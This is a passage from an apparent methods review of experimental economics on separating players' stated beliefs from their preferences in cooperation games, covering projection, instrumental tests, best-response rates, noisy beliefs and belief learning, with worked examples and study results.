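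After ten more rounds in fixed groups, participants divided money with a stranger again. About 41 percent had become less generous, 28 percent more generous, and the rest had not changed. People whose group members contributed more in the last round tended to become more generous. Because the shifts went both ways, average generosity changed little. Individual shifts could also have cancelled out in Fischbacher and Gächter's schedules, which looked alike before and after play but came from different people. In a long game, a low contribution may therefore reflect a loss of willingness since the researcher measured it.

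### Estimating preferences and beliefs together

Ackermann and Murphy used regression to relate their measures to contributions. Researchers can instead write a formula for what players value and estimate its unknown parameters by finding those that make the observed choices most likely. Bellemare and colleagues estimated such a structural model for proposers in the ultimatum game, using the proposers' stated beliefs as an input.

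Such models need a rule that allows for mistakes, since real players do not always pick the option they value more. A common one is the softmax or logit rule. If cooperating is worth G more to a player than defecting, then

probability of cooperating = 1 / (1 + e^(−G/τ)),

where τ measures how erratic the player is. For the inequity-averse player in the example game, G is 5p − 4. With τ = 1, this player cooperates 27 percent of the time at a belief of 0.6 and 62 percent of the time at 0.9. A defection at 0.9 is then only weak evidence of selfishness, and the researcher needs many choices, preferably at different payoffs, to estimate the parameters.

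The results depend on which motives the formula includes. In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) estimated individual preferences from choices in social dilemmas. They included a motive that most models leave out, a Kantian concern, which leads a player to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Van Leeuwen and Alger found that two or three preference types described their participants well, and that every type had this concern.

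A standard way to write it puts a weight k on the payoff that would result if both players made the same choice, and 1 − k on the player's own expected payoff. In the example game, the gain from cooperating is then

2k − (1 − k)(1 + p).

A player with k above 1/2 cooperates whatever they believe, and a player with k below 1/3 never cooperates. A player with k between these values cooperates only if p is low enough. These players' choices and beliefs in this one game look just like those of the altruists in the earlier table, although these players do not care about the co-player's points. Varying the payoffs can distinguish the two types, because an altruist responds to what the co-player would gain, while a Kantian player responds to what both would get if they acted alike.

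Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, estimated people's preferences and their beliefs about other people's preferences on the same scale. Participants met the same partners repeatedly. In some rounds they chose between two ways of dividing points with a partner, and in others they predicted which division the partner would choose. The points varied at random between 1 and 5. The partner had no say in the participant's choices, so those choices show what the participant values, unaffected by expectations about what the partner will do, while the predictions show what the participant thinks the partner values.

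In the model, the predictor starts with a range of possible values for the partner's self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt, and works out which division such a partner would probably choose. After seeing the actual choice, the predictor gives more weight to the values that made it likely, and uses the revised weights the next time they meet this partner.

Most people put some positive weight on a stranger's points but valued their own about nine times as much. They disliked being ahead more than being behind, but expected others to dislike being behind more. Nunnari and Pozzi's averages of earlier studies show the opposite pattern for people's own preferences. This may be partly because Stanley and colleagues chose their formula from 526 candidates and estimated altruism separately from the dislike of inequality, so the parameters do not mean quite the same thing.

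If the gap between what people want and what they think others want also exists in cooperation games, it could cause the pessimism that belief questions are meant to detect. Someone who underestimates how much others dislike being ahead, and overestimates how much others dislike being behind, will expect too little cooperation.

However, a model of this kind cannot replace a contribution schedule. The partners in these games could neither cooperate nor defect, so the choices don't show whether a person repays cooperation because it was kind. Inconsistent predictions are also hard to interpret. They could come from a careless predictor or from one who thinks the partner is erratic, and Stanley and colleagues use a single parameter for both.

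## Testing whether beliefs drive choices or choices drive beliefs

Players who cooperate usually expect more cooperation than players who defect. In the London experiment on hedging, first movers who cooperated guessed that about six of the nine others would repay cooperation, while those who defected guessed fewer than three. The guesses would look the same whether optimism made people cooperate or people chose first and then assumed that others were like them.

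### Four explanations for the same correlation

Beliefs may cause choices, as they do for the inequity-averse player in the example game.

Choices, or the inclinations behind them, may also cause beliefs. Under projection, also called the false consensus effect, a player inclined to defect takes that inclination as evidence that others share it, and sincerely expects them to defect. Under justification, a player who has already defected reports expecting others to defect in order to excuse the choice. In both cases, the data show defectors expecting defection.

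Finally, a third factor may influence both beliefs and choices. People who grew up among trustworthy neighbours may enjoy cooperating and also expect it from others. The experiment can also introduce such a factor, for instance by letting some groups talk before they choose.

Several of these can operate at once, but they lead to different predictions. Credible news that most people cooperate should persuade many players who defected out of pessimism to cooperate. Selfish players who project their selfishness onto others will correct their beliefs but still defect.

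### Players compared with observers

*Behavior, communication, and assumptions about other people's behavior in a commons dilemma* (Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee, 1977) was an early attempt to separate these explanations. Groups of eight people chose once between cooperating and defecting. The stakes, described in *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980), were high for a laboratory experiment. Everyone earned $2.50 if all eight cooperated and nothing if all defected. Each cooperator added $1.50 to everyone else's earnings, but a player always earned $8 more by defecting than by cooperating. Some participants were in tears afterwards, and some wanted to leave by the back door to avoid the people who had double-crossed them.

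Defectors expected much more defection than cooperators did. In a second experiment, Dawes and colleagues also asked observers, who had no choice to make, to predict what the players would do. The players' predictions varied more than the observers'. If players had formed their beliefs from what they saw and heard before choosing, observers with the same information should have disagreed just as much. The researchers concluded that the players' decisions were affecting their expectations.

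This inference assumes that observers differ from players only in not having to choose, but observers may also think less hard about the game because they have less at stake. Palfrey and Wang's observers also gave less extreme predictions than players did, in a game with no option to cooperate. Some of the extra variation in players' predictions may therefore come from playing any game, whether or not it involves cooperation. Comparing players with observers also cannot distinguish projection from justification, because observers lack both an inclination to project and a choice to justify.

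The same study shows how a third factor, communication, can create a correlation between beliefs and choices. In groups that could communicate, 72 percent of players cooperated, compared with 31 percent in groups that could not. Discussion can make people feel bound by a promise and also raise their expectations of others. A researcher who pooled all the groups would find that players who expected more cooperation also cooperated more, even if no player's belief had affected their choice.

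### When judging others by oneself is reasonable

Dawes argued in 1989 that projection need not be a mistake. A player's own choice is evidence about how people behave in the game, and a player with no other evidence should use it.

Suppose a player has no idea what share of people cooperate and considers every share from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. After observing n people, of whom k cooperate, Bayes' rule gives an expected share of

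(k + 1) / (n + 2).

If players observe only their own choice, n is 1. A cooperator should then expect 2/3 of the others to cooperate, and a defector 1/3. Two people who reason perfectly from the same starting point therefore end up 33 percentage points apart. With nine other players, they would expect six and three cooperators respectively, close to the average guesses in London.

The gap between cooperators' and defectors' expectations should shrink as they learn about others. Suppose a cooperator and a defector each see the choices of 20 other people, eight of whom cooperated. If each counts their own choice as one more observation, the cooperator should expect 10/23 of people to cooperate, or 43 percent, and the defector 9/23, or 39 percent. Only giving one's own choice more weight than another person's should be called "false consensus". If each gave their own choice the weight of five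 people, for example, the cooperator would expect 52 percent and the defector 33 percent.

Engelmann and Strobel (2000) tested for a false consensus effect by giving participants representative information about others' choices and paying them for accurate predictions. In an earlier version of *Preferences and Beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2009) report that the participants clearly used their own choices as evidence about others' but did not give them too much weight. They therefore prefer the term "consensus effect".

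Projection can be rational on Bayesian grounds, but that doesn't make the correlation between beliefs and choices easier to interpret. Even a perfectly rational defector is pessimistic partly because of being a defector. If the co-player is a copy of the same language model, a player's own inclination is far better evidence than a sample of one. A belief that began as projection can still affect what the player does next, so a researcher has to test both whether choices affect beliefs and whether beliefs affect choices.

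### One person in both roles

Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2014), in *Preferences and Beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, tested both links by having each person play both roles in the London game. Each player received 10 units if the first mover defected and 14 if both cooperated. If only the first mover cooperated, the first mover received 7 and the second mover 17.

The second mover responds to a known choice, so the second move reveals what that person wants, whereas the first mover has to guess how the other player will respond. A first mover who cares only about money earns 7 + 7b on average by cooperating, where b is the probability that the other player cooperates in return, so cooperating pays if b is at least 3/7, or about 43 percent.

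Inequity aversion predicts that, at any given belief, people who reciprocate cooperation should be less willing to cooperate as first movers. A player with envy and guilt parameters of 0.6 would reciprocate, since exploiting the first mover is worth 17 − 0.6 × 10 = 11 to this player. But being exploited would be worth only 1, so the same player would cooperate as first mover only if they believed the other player was at least 69 percent likely to reciprocate. In earlier experiments, however, people who reciprocated were more likely to cooperate as first movers. Either they expected more cooperation from others, which Blanco and colleagues call the indirect channel, or they had a general taste for cooperating in both roles, the direct channel.

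The full experiment had 160 students. Between their two moves, the 60 students from the hedging test guessed how many of the nine others had repaid cooperation. Another 60 learned the true number instead, and the remaining 40 neither guessed nor learned it.

| Cooperated as first mover | No guess or information (40 people) | Guessed the number (60 people) | Learned the true number (60 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
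| Of those who repaid cooperation | 10 of 22 (45%) | 27 of 32 (84%) | 23 of 33 (70%) |
| Of those who exploited it | 1 of 18 (6%) | 6 of 28 (21%) | 11 of 27 (41%) |

The guesses support the indirect channel. People who had repaid cooperation guessed much higher numbers than people who had exploited it, and the first moves followed the guesses closely. All 17 people who guessed three or fewer defected, and all 13 who guessed seven or more cooperated. Of the 30 in between, 20 cooperated, which is what a selfish player with such a belief should do.

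Asking for a guess also raised the overall rate of first-mover cooperation from 27.5 to 55 percent and widened the gap between the two types. Croson found that asking reduced cooperation, but defection always paid more in those games, whereas here cooperating was the more profitable first move on average. The link between type, belief and choice may therefore be weaker when first movers are not asked for a guess.

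### Replacing the belief with a fact

The group that learned the true number provides the stronger test. People who know that five of the nine others repaid cooperation don't need to infer this from their own choice. If only the indirect channel were at work, people with the same information should make the same first move on average, whatever they did as second mover.

With the number of others they learned had repaid held constant, people who had repaid cooperation were still 26 percentage points more likely to cooperate as first mover, although this narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.056). The coefficients in the 2009 version imply that, among people who learned that five others had repaid, about 71 percent of the repayers and 45 percent of the exploiters would cooperate. The text of both versions puts the difference at three to seven points, which does not fit those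 coefficients. With only 60 people, the result is suggestive evidence of a direct channel. Blanco and colleagues found similar results when they included the information in the analysis in other ways.

The raw percentages in the table would not have been enough. In a session where most people repay cooperation, everyone receives good news and has reason to cooperate as first mover. First-mover and second-mover cooperation would then be correlated across sessions even if everyone responded only to the news.

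The test works only if people believe the number and realise that it applies to them. In pilot sessions with a briefer explanation, the information had no significant effect on first moves. The experimenters then added spoken examples, explaining for instance that if nine out of nine had repaid, the co-player had certainly repaid. Even so, Blanco and colleagues could not rule out that some people discounted a number that clashed with their own inclination. They do cite later work by Engelmann and Strobel that found no sign of people updating too little.

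Between 53 and 55 percent of people repaid cooperation in each of the three groups, which suggests that they did not do so strategically, to improve the number that others would see and so encourage them to cooperate.

The comparison between the groups suggests that statistical controls may not solve the problem. Among those who guessed, the second move did almost nothing to help predict the first once the analysis included the guess. From these data alone, a researcher would have concluded that willingness to cooperate has no direct effect. But the guess could take ten values and the second move only two, so the guess may have captured how strongly a person wanted to cooperate as well as what he or she expected. Controlling for a measure of willingness as crude as the second move would then leave some of the effect of willingness attributed to the stated belief.

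### Shifting beliefs at random

Another way to test whether beliefs cause choices is to change beliefs at random. In *Beliefs and actions in the trust game*, Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker (2014) used a random draw to raise or lower the amount the second mover sent back, and only the first mover knew the result. First movers whose draw raised the repayment had reason to expect more, however trusting or generous they were to begin with.

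Economists call such a draw an instrument. In the simplest case, there are only two possible draws. Suppose the better draw raises the average stated expectation by 8 points and the average amount sent by 4 units. Each point of expected repayment then raises the amount sent by 4/8 = 0.5 units. Projection cannot produce this result, because participants' own inclination to cooperate does not affect the draw.

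In the experiment, beliefs had a significant effect on the amounts sent. In the 2012 version of the paper, Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that this effect was only slightly, and not significantly, smaller than an ordinary correlation suggests. They consider this consistent with a mild influence of social norms or other omitted factors.

Projection may still have been stronger than this small difference suggests. Projection makes the ordinary correlation too large and careless or imprecise reports make it too small, so these two errors, which the instrument avoids, can partly cancel.

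For the method to work, the draw must change beliefs, must be unrelated to what players want, and must affect the amount sent only by changing what the first mover expects to get back. Randomisation takes care of the second condition, and the researcher can check the first. The third is an assumption, and it could fail in at least two ways:

- If a higher repayment leaves the second mover with less, a first mover who cares about the second mover's earnings or about equality may respond to that directly.
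- People may value money from a lucky draw differently from money that another person chooses to return. Bohnet and co-authors, whose experiment Blanco and colleagues describe, found that first movers demanded a higher chance of repayment when a person decided than when a random device did.

The second problem also limits how far the result generalizes. A player whose expectations rise because of a lottery has learned nothing about the other player's goodwill, which may be what a conditional cooperator cares about most.

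In 2013, Smith examined the same causal question in repeated public goods games, where the data may already contain an instrument. The others' contributions in the previous round do not depend on the player, and they strongly shift the player's beliefs, as they did in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, so they can be used in place of the random draw.

The assumption is much harder to defend here. A player may give more after a generous round out of gratitude, or because generosity now seems normal, without expecting the others to give more in the next round. In a fixed group, the others may also have been generous because the player was generous earlier, so the instrument depends on the player's own preferences, which it should not. Reshuffling the groups after each round reduces both problems because the player no longer faces the same people, but a changed mood or sense of what is normal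 can carry over to a new group.

### Letting players watch each other contribute

Levati and Zultan (2009), in *Cycles of conditional cooperation in a real-time voluntary contribution mechanism*, object to relying on correlations between beliefs and choices because people may project their own choices onto others. They also object to contribution schedules, because asking for a separate answer at every level of cooperation may suggest that the answers should differ. They instead used a game in which players can respond to what others are actually doing.

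Groups of four in Jena played four rounds of a public goods game with a marginal return of 0.5. Two members of each group had 15 units and two had 5. During each three-minute round, players could add one unit at a time to the common pot and could not take anything back. Players in half of the 36 groups saw each contribution as it happened, while the rest saw no contributions until the round was over.

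| | Contributions visible at once | Visible only after the round |
|---|---|---|
| Average group contribution (out of 40) | 24.9 | 19.8 |
| Players who gave nothing in a round | 3.1% | 14.9% |
| Average cycle length, richer players | 1.89 | 1.52 |
| Average cycle length, poorer players | 2.31 | 1.59 |

Cycle length measures how much a player waits for others to contribute. It is the number of players, including that player, who contribute between one of the player's clicks and the next. Someone who gives several units in a row has cycles of 1, while someone who waits for all three others each time has cycles of 4. Longer cycles in the groups with immediate information suggest that players waited for others to contribute first.

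A slower pace could produce some of this difference. Players who could see the others waited longer between clicks, and slower clicking gives the others more time to contribute in between, even if the player ignores what they do. Levati and Zultan therefore also compared the cycles with randomly ordered sequences of the same contributions, and concluded that conditional cooperation was common and stable over the rounds.

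In this design, players see what others contribute instead of having to predict it, at least for contributions already made. Its main assumption is that players who wait for others do so because they prefer to match them. But a selfish player can also contribute to get others to contribute. After the return from the pot, a player loses 0.5 units for each unit contributed and gains 0.5 for each unit that someone else adds in response. A player can therefore profit from a click if they expect it to prompt more than one further unit from the others. The clicks do not reveal this expectation, which is itself a belief about co-players.

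The method also does not show why people cooperate or defect when they have to choose without seeing each other's choices. Its results are evidence that many people respond to cooperation, so a change in their beliefs could affect what they choose. It remains unclear whether the beliefs people state in an ordinary game cause their choices or reflect them.

### Adding a causal test to a correlation

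An evaluator who has found only that cooperators are more optimistic should add a group of players whose beliefs shift for a reason unrelated to their preferences. In a prisoner's dilemma, this is possible without deceiving anyone:

1. Form two pools of ten earlier participants, one with nine cooperators and one with three.
2. Describe both pools to every new player, so that everyone gets the same impression of what is normal.
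3. Draw one of the pools at random for each player, say which one it is, and choose the co-player from it.
4. Ask for the probability that this co-player cooperated, and then for the player's own choice. Leave out the probability question for a random part of the sample to check whether asking changes play.

Suppose the average stated belief is 80 percent for the cooperative pool and 40 percent for the other, and that 50 percent of players cooperate with the first pool and 30 percent with the second. The 40-point difference in beliefs has then raised cooperation by 20 points. If players in the original study who were 40 points more optimistic cooperated 60 points more often, only about a third of that association reflects an effect of beliefs on choices. The rest comes from projection, justification or a factor that influences both beliefs and choices.

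Like the test for an elicitation effect, this one needs a large sample. The pools should also differ widely, because only players whose thresholds lie between the two probabilities will change their choices in response to the news. A player with a threshold of 0.95, for example, will defect against either pool.

The evaluator should also measure willingness separately, with a contribution schedule or a second move, and check whether that measure predicts choices among players who face the same pool. If it does, preferences affect choices directly, even if they seemed to have no effect when the original analysis controlled for stated beliefs.

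If the evaluator can't collect new data, they can still count the defectors who expected defection. That count is best treated as a rough upper limit on how many players defected out of pessimism, because some of those defectors would have defected whatever they expected.

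## Checking whether players act on the beliefs they state

A stated belief can explain a defection only if the player acted on it. Researchers usually check this with the best-response rate, the share of choices that would earn the most on average if the player's stated belief were correct.

### Computing the rate

*Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games* (Rey-Biel, 2004) includes the following game. Payoffs are in pounds, with the row player's listed first.

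| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 5, 7 | 5, 7 | 4, 8 |
| **Middle** | 2, 10 | 11, 1 | 3, 9 |
| **Down** | 1, 11 | 10, 2 | 3, 9 |

Suppose a row player expects five of ten column players to choose left, one to choose centre and four to choose right, which is close to the average forecast in the experiment. The expected payoffs are:

- Up: 0.5 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = £4.60
- Middle: 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 11 + 0.4 × 3 = £3.30
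- Down: 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = £2.70

Up is the only best response. Middle earns this player £1.30 less on average than Up, and Down earns £1.90 less. The researcher repeats the calculation for every player and game, and counts how often players chose a best response.

A player who picks at random among three actions chooses the best response to their stated belief a third of the time. If a share s of choices follow the stated belief and the rest are random picks among n actions, the best-response rate is s + (1 − s)/n. With three actions, a rate of 52 percent implies that only about 28 percent of choices followed the belief.

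Random picking is an easy benchmark to beat when one action is popular. If 80 percent of players choose Up, and Up is the best response to 80 percent of the forecasts, at least 64 percent of choices will be best responses even if choices and forecasts are unrelated. A researcher can allow for this by shuffling the forecasts among the players of each game and recalculating the best-response rate.

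### Why the test needs a different game

A selfish player in the example game should defect whatever they believe, so every defection counts as a best response and every act of cooperation as an error. If 60 percent of players defect, the best-response rate is 60 percent. Shuffling the players' beliefs among them would not change that rate, so the test can't show whether they used their beliefs.

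Using each player's own cooperation threshold would be better in principle. But researchers often have to infer thresholds from choices, so a mismatch could mean that the player ignored the belief or that the researcher got the threshold wrong.

Most tests therefore use games in which the best action depends on the belief and players plausibly care only about their own earnings. In Rey-Biel's constant-sum games, the two payoffs always add up to £12. An altruist who puts weight w on the other player's payoff values receiving x pounds at x + w(12 − x), or (1 − w)x + 12w. This rises with x whenever w is below 1, so such an altruist ranks the actions as a selfish player with the same beliefs would.

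Strong inequity aversion could still affect choices, since a player with a guilt parameter above 0.5 would rather both players got £6 than get £7 and leave the other £5. To test this, Rey-Biel included an even split in one cell of every game in half of the sessions, and changed that cell to a split of £5 and £7 in the other half. Choices hardly differed, although a £1 difference may have been too small to matter.

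Sequential cooperation games do allow this test. In the London experiment, a first mover who cared only about money should have cooperated if they guessed that at least four of the nine others would repay cooperation. By that standard, 50 of the 60 people who made a guess (83 percent) chose the best response to it, although projection could also produce such a high rate.

### Two experiments with different answers

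Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had people play 14 games with three actions per player. Participants played each game once and learned no results until the end. In almost half of the games, they did not best respond to their own stated beliefs.

In a similar experiment by Rey-Biel, players acted on their stated beliefs more often. Eighty students at University College London, none of them economists, played ten constant-sum games, also without feedback. They forecast how many of ten opponents would choose each action, and 73 percent of their own choices were best responses to these forecasts. The published version, *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (Rey-Biel, 2009), reported a rate of 67.2 percent for a set that also included games where the total payoff varied.

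Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, compared these and other results, including those of Ivanov (2011) and of Manski and Neri's (2013) hide-and-seek game with two boxes, and ran their own experiment with four actions. The last column below uses the earlier formula, which assumes that choices ignoring the belief were random.

| Experiment | Actions | Best-response rate | Implied share of choices that follow the belief |
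|---|---|---|---|
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 28% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, beliefs stated first | 3 | 59% | 39% |
| Rey-Biel, varying total | 3 | 65% | 47% |
| Rey-Biel, constant total | 3 | 69% | 54% |
| Ivanov, larger games | 3 | 68% | 52% |
| Ivanov, smaller games | 2 | 57% | 14% |
| Manski and Neri | 2 | 89% | 78% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68% | 57% |

Constant-sum payoffs probably explain only a small part of the gap between the first two experiments. In Rey-Biel's published study, they raised the rate of best responses to stated beliefs by about 4 percentage points, and even the games with varying totals had a much higher rate than Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found. Rey-Biel also suggests that single-digit payoffs made best responses easier to calculate, and that asking for frequencies instead of probabilities helped. Nobody has varied these features one at a time,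 so their separate effects are unknown.

Complexity matters, but Ivanov's results show that the number of actions is a poor measure of it. In eight of Rey-Biel's ten games, players could find the equilibrium by repeatedly ruling out any action that always earns less than another one. In the other two, where this was impossible, only about half of the choices were best responses.

Neither experiment gave feedback, so it cannot explain the gap. Feedback also isn't needed to explain why Nyarko and Schotter's players, who saw results over 60 rounds, reached 75 percent. Their game had only two actions, so the implied share of choices that followed the belief was 50 percent, about the same as in Rey-Biel's games.

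Many of the errors also cost players little. Rey-Biel's players lost about 30 pence per game on average by not best responding, whereas always choosing the worst action would have cost them about £3. The average loss was a little over £1 per error, but only one of the ten games counted for payment, so each error reduced expected earnings by 11 or 12 pence.

### Careless choices and systematic ones

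Cheap errors should be more common than expensive ones if players use their beliefs but choose somewhat erratically. The logit rule, used earlier for two actions, describes this for any number of them. If πₖ is the expected payoff of action k at the player's belief, then

probability of choosing k = e^(πₖ/τ) / (e^(π₁/τ) + e^(π₂/τ) + …).

With τ at £1, the row player in the worked example chooses Up 70 percent of the time, Middle 19 percent and Down 11 percent. With τ at £3, the player chooses them 46, 30 and 24 percent of the time. An erratic player can therefore have a low best-response rate while still using the stated belief. But the action with the higher expected payoff remains more likely at every value of τ, so if most players with this forecast chose Middle, the logit rule could not explain it at any τ.

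Such players would be acting on a different belief. If left and right are equally likely, Middle earns more than Up when the chance of centre is above 25 percent. A row player who thinks opponents pick at random puts that chance at 33 percent and chooses Middle, hoping for £11. But column players always earn more from right than from centre, so a row player who considers their payoffs should hardly expect centre.

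Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker tested whether people act on the beliefs they state. They used one logit rule to estimate the belief that best explained people's actions, and another to estimate the belief that best explained their reports, given how the experiment paid for accuracy. If people had used the same belief in both tasks and merely made mistakes, the two estimates should have agreed. Schotter and Trevino note that the test rejected the hypothesis of a shared belief in most of the games.

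An earlier version of *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* also suggests that people paid more attention to their opponents' incentives when stating beliefs than when playing. They acted as if their opponents were less strategic than the stated beliefs implied. Rey-Biel's players mostly avoided this mistake. In the game above, 95 percent of the row players chose Up.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the same mismatch would make some people look more altruistic than they are. A player might predict defection after thinking about the co-player's temptation to defect, but cooperate because of a vague optimism that the prediction didn't reflect.

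Getting people to think before they choose does not seem to be enough to make them act on their stated beliefs. In *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2021) had people rate how much they valued each pair of payoffs and then state their beliefs before choosing. Only just over half of the choices in the eight games were best responses to those beliefs.

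Other motives can also make a choice look inconsistent with a belief. Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, studied a game in which two players take turns either ending the game or continuing, and both can gain if it continues long enough. Players chose the move that would earn them the most money, given their stated beliefs, less often in this game than in a version where the total payoff stayed constant. They may have been willing to give up money for a better joint result, but a constant total may also make the game easier to think about.

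### When the belief itself wavers

Players may also look inconsistent because their beliefs change between the report and the choice. Wolff and Folli propose that people draw a probability from a range of plausible values each time they need one, rather than keeping a fixed one in mind.

Suppose the inequity-averse player with a threshold of 0.8 draws a belief once when choosing and once when reporting, and each draw is equally likely to be 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The player cooperates, or reports a belief above the threshold, only after drawing 0.9. If the two draws are independent, the choice and the report agree only 56 percent of the time ((1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9), even though the player never makes a mistake about the payoffs and always acts on a sincere belief.

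In Wolff and Folli's main experiment, 55 people in Konstanz chose one of four boxes in each of 24 rounds. They won €7 if they avoided the box that a randomly selected participant in an earlier experiment had chosen. Before each choice, they saw between 0 and 360 choices from that earlier experiment. To the researchers' surprise, more information did not raise the best-response rate.

The researchers propose that information makes people more certain only if it agrees with what they already thought. Otherwise it can leave them torn between their first idea and the data. The two effects cancelled out on average, but both appeared when the researchers separated the cases. Because they developed this model after seeing the main result, their follow-up experiments are stronger evidence for it than that result. In one, they asked the belief question again after seven seconds without giving new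 information, and people often changed their answers in the cases where the model predicted they would.

People who are more certain of their beliefs do not always act on them more consistently. Hyndman and co-authors, whose work Schotter and Trevino describe, found that people followed their beliefs most reliably when they gave one action a probability above 85 percent, but Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found the opposite.

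Friedman and Ward (2025), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, measured noise in beliefs separately from noise in actions. In their games, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The researchers varied one of the first player's prizes from 1 to 80 and kept the other prizes at 20. In the part of the experiment that elicited beliefs, 110 students in New York played each of six such games five times, mixed in with other games, and received no feedback. Each time, they stated the probability that an earlier player had chosen a particular action, then chose their own action.

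| | Player with varying prizes | Player with equal prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between a person's highest and lowest report for the same game | 25 points | 21 points |
| Best-response rate | 64% | 85% |
| Average prediction error with only action noise | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Average prediction error with only belief noise | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Average prediction error if choices were random | 0.36 | 0.41 |

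The last three rows show how far predicted choice frequencies were from the actual ones. Friedman and Ward isolated action noise by replacing each person's reports for a game with their median report and allowing for erratic choices. They isolated belief noise by keeping all the reports and assuming a best response to each one. Both versions predicted choices about equally well, so the two kinds of noise seem to matter to a similar degree.

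When the same person reported a higher probability, their choices tended to change accordingly, so the variation in reports was not just typing errors or careless answers. Among players with equal prizes, this held even when both reports implied the same best response.

Choices alone often cannot show whether the noise is in players' beliefs or in their actions. Friedman (2022), in *Stochastic Equilibria*, found that a model in which players respond perfectly to noisy beliefs can make similar predictions to models with noisy actions in several classes of games. Researchers can get more information by repeating the belief question without feedback. If a player's reports range from 70 to 90 percent, they fall on both sides of an 80 percent threshold, so a mismatch between one report and one choice is weak evidence that the player ignores their beliefs.

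### Inaccurate beliefs that still favour the right action

Noisy-choice models often assume that beliefs are correct. In a quantal response equilibrium, for instance, players choose by a rule such as logit, but they know exactly how often others choose each action. Goeree and Louis (2017), in *M Equilibrium*, consider this implausible for people who make mistakes, and replace it with two weaker conditions:

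- Players choose an action more often the higher its expected payoff is, given their beliefs.
- Their beliefs rank the actions in the same order as the other players' real choice frequencies would.

The row player in the worked example meets the second condition despite a poor forecast. This player expected 50 percent of opponents to choose left, 10 percent centre and 40 percent right, but the real shares were 30, 0 and 70 percent. At those shares, Up earns £4.30 on average, Middle £2.70 and Down £2.40, so the three choices rank in the same order as under the forecast. The row players' choices also fit the first condition, since 95 percent chose Up, 5 percent Middle and nobody Down.

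Goeree and Louis tested the idea with five versions of an asymmetric matching game, designed so that standard equilibrium, quantal response equilibrium and a common model of limited strategic thinking each predicted the same behaviour in all five. But both choices and beliefs differed substantially between versions. Beliefs also varied between people and did not match what others did. These results contradict the older models but are compatible with M equilibrium.

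M equilibrium is easier to satisfy because it predicts a range of outcomes instead of a single point. The range for choices is still fairly narrow. With two players and three actions each, one M equilibrium typically covers at most 1/36 of all possible combinations of choice frequencies. The range for beliefs can be much wider, and in some games it includes every possible belief. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, defection is the best choice for selfish players whatever they expect the other player to do, so no belief they state can contradict the theory.

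For a conditional cooperator, the second condition separates harmless belief errors from those that change the choice. A player with a threshold of 80 percent might expect 60 percent of others to cooperate. If 70 percent do, the belief is wrong, but defecting is still better for this player. If 90 percent do, the same belief leads the player to defect when cooperating would have been better.

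## Tracking beliefs over repeated play

Players who face the same partner over many rounds update their beliefs as they see what the partner does. A researcher can ask for a new prediction before every round or infer beliefs from the history of play. Either way, a player's move may not match what they expect in the current round, because they may choose it for its effect on later rounds.

### Inferring beliefs from past moves

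The usual formula for inferring beliefs is weighted fictitious play. It assumes that players judge how likely the co-player is to cooperate by how often he or she has done so, with less weight on older rounds. Let cₜ be 1 if the co-player cooperated in round t and 0 if not. The inferred belief for the next round is

bₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + γcₜ₋₁ + γ²cₜ₋₂ + … + γᵗ⁻¹c₁) / (1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵗ⁻¹).

If the discount weight γ is 1, every round counts equally and the belief is the share of rounds in which the co-player cooperated. If γ is 0, only the last round counts.

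Suppose the co-player defects in round 1 and cooperates in rounds 2 to 4. With γ at 0.5, the four rounds have weights of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 1.875. The three cooperative rounds account for 1.75 of this, so the inferred belief is 1.75/1.875, or 93 percent.

| Discount weight γ | Belief after one defection, then three cooperative moves | Belief after three cooperative moves, then one defection |
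|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 47% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

If a player with a cooperation threshold of 80 percent defects after the first of these histories, a researcher who sets γ at 1 will attribute the defection to pessimism, while one who sets it at 0.5 will attribute it to unwillingness to cooperate. Researchers usually pick the γ that best explains the players' choices, but this requires assumptions about what the players want. Inferred beliefs therefore provide a less independent way to separate beliefs from preferences than stated beliefs do.

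The formula also gives no belief for round 1. Rutström and Wilcox add a starting belief that counts as a certain number of rounds of experience. If a player starts at 50 percent and that belief counts as two rounds, then with γ = 1 the belief after the first history is (1 + 3)/(2 + 4), or 67 percent instead of 75.

### Stated beliefs that swing from round to round

Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, compared the two kinds of belief in this game:

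| | Column player chooses green | Column player chooses red |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player chooses green** | Row 6, column 2 | Row 3, column 5 |
| **Row player chooses red** | Row 3, column 5 | Row 5, column 3 |

The payoffs always add up to 8 points. Twenty-eight New York University students played 60 rounds with the same opponent. Before each round, they stated the probability of the opponent's next move and could earn up to 10 cents for accuracy.

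The students' stated beliefs changed by 28 percentage points on average from one round to the next. One student's average change was 5 points and another's was 77. Beliefs inferred by weighting all past observations equally move far less, since after 30 rounds a new observation can shift them by only about 3 points. The stated beliefs differed from these inferred beliefs by about 25 points on average, and the gap did not shrink over time. For comparison, two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 100 would differ by 33 on average.

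Even so, the stated beliefs explained the students' own choices much better.

| | Stated belief | Inferred, all rounds equal | Inferred, last round only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that were best responses to it | about 75% | about 55% | about 55% |
| Choices that fit this belief and neither of the others (out of 1,680) | 302 | 67 | 92 |

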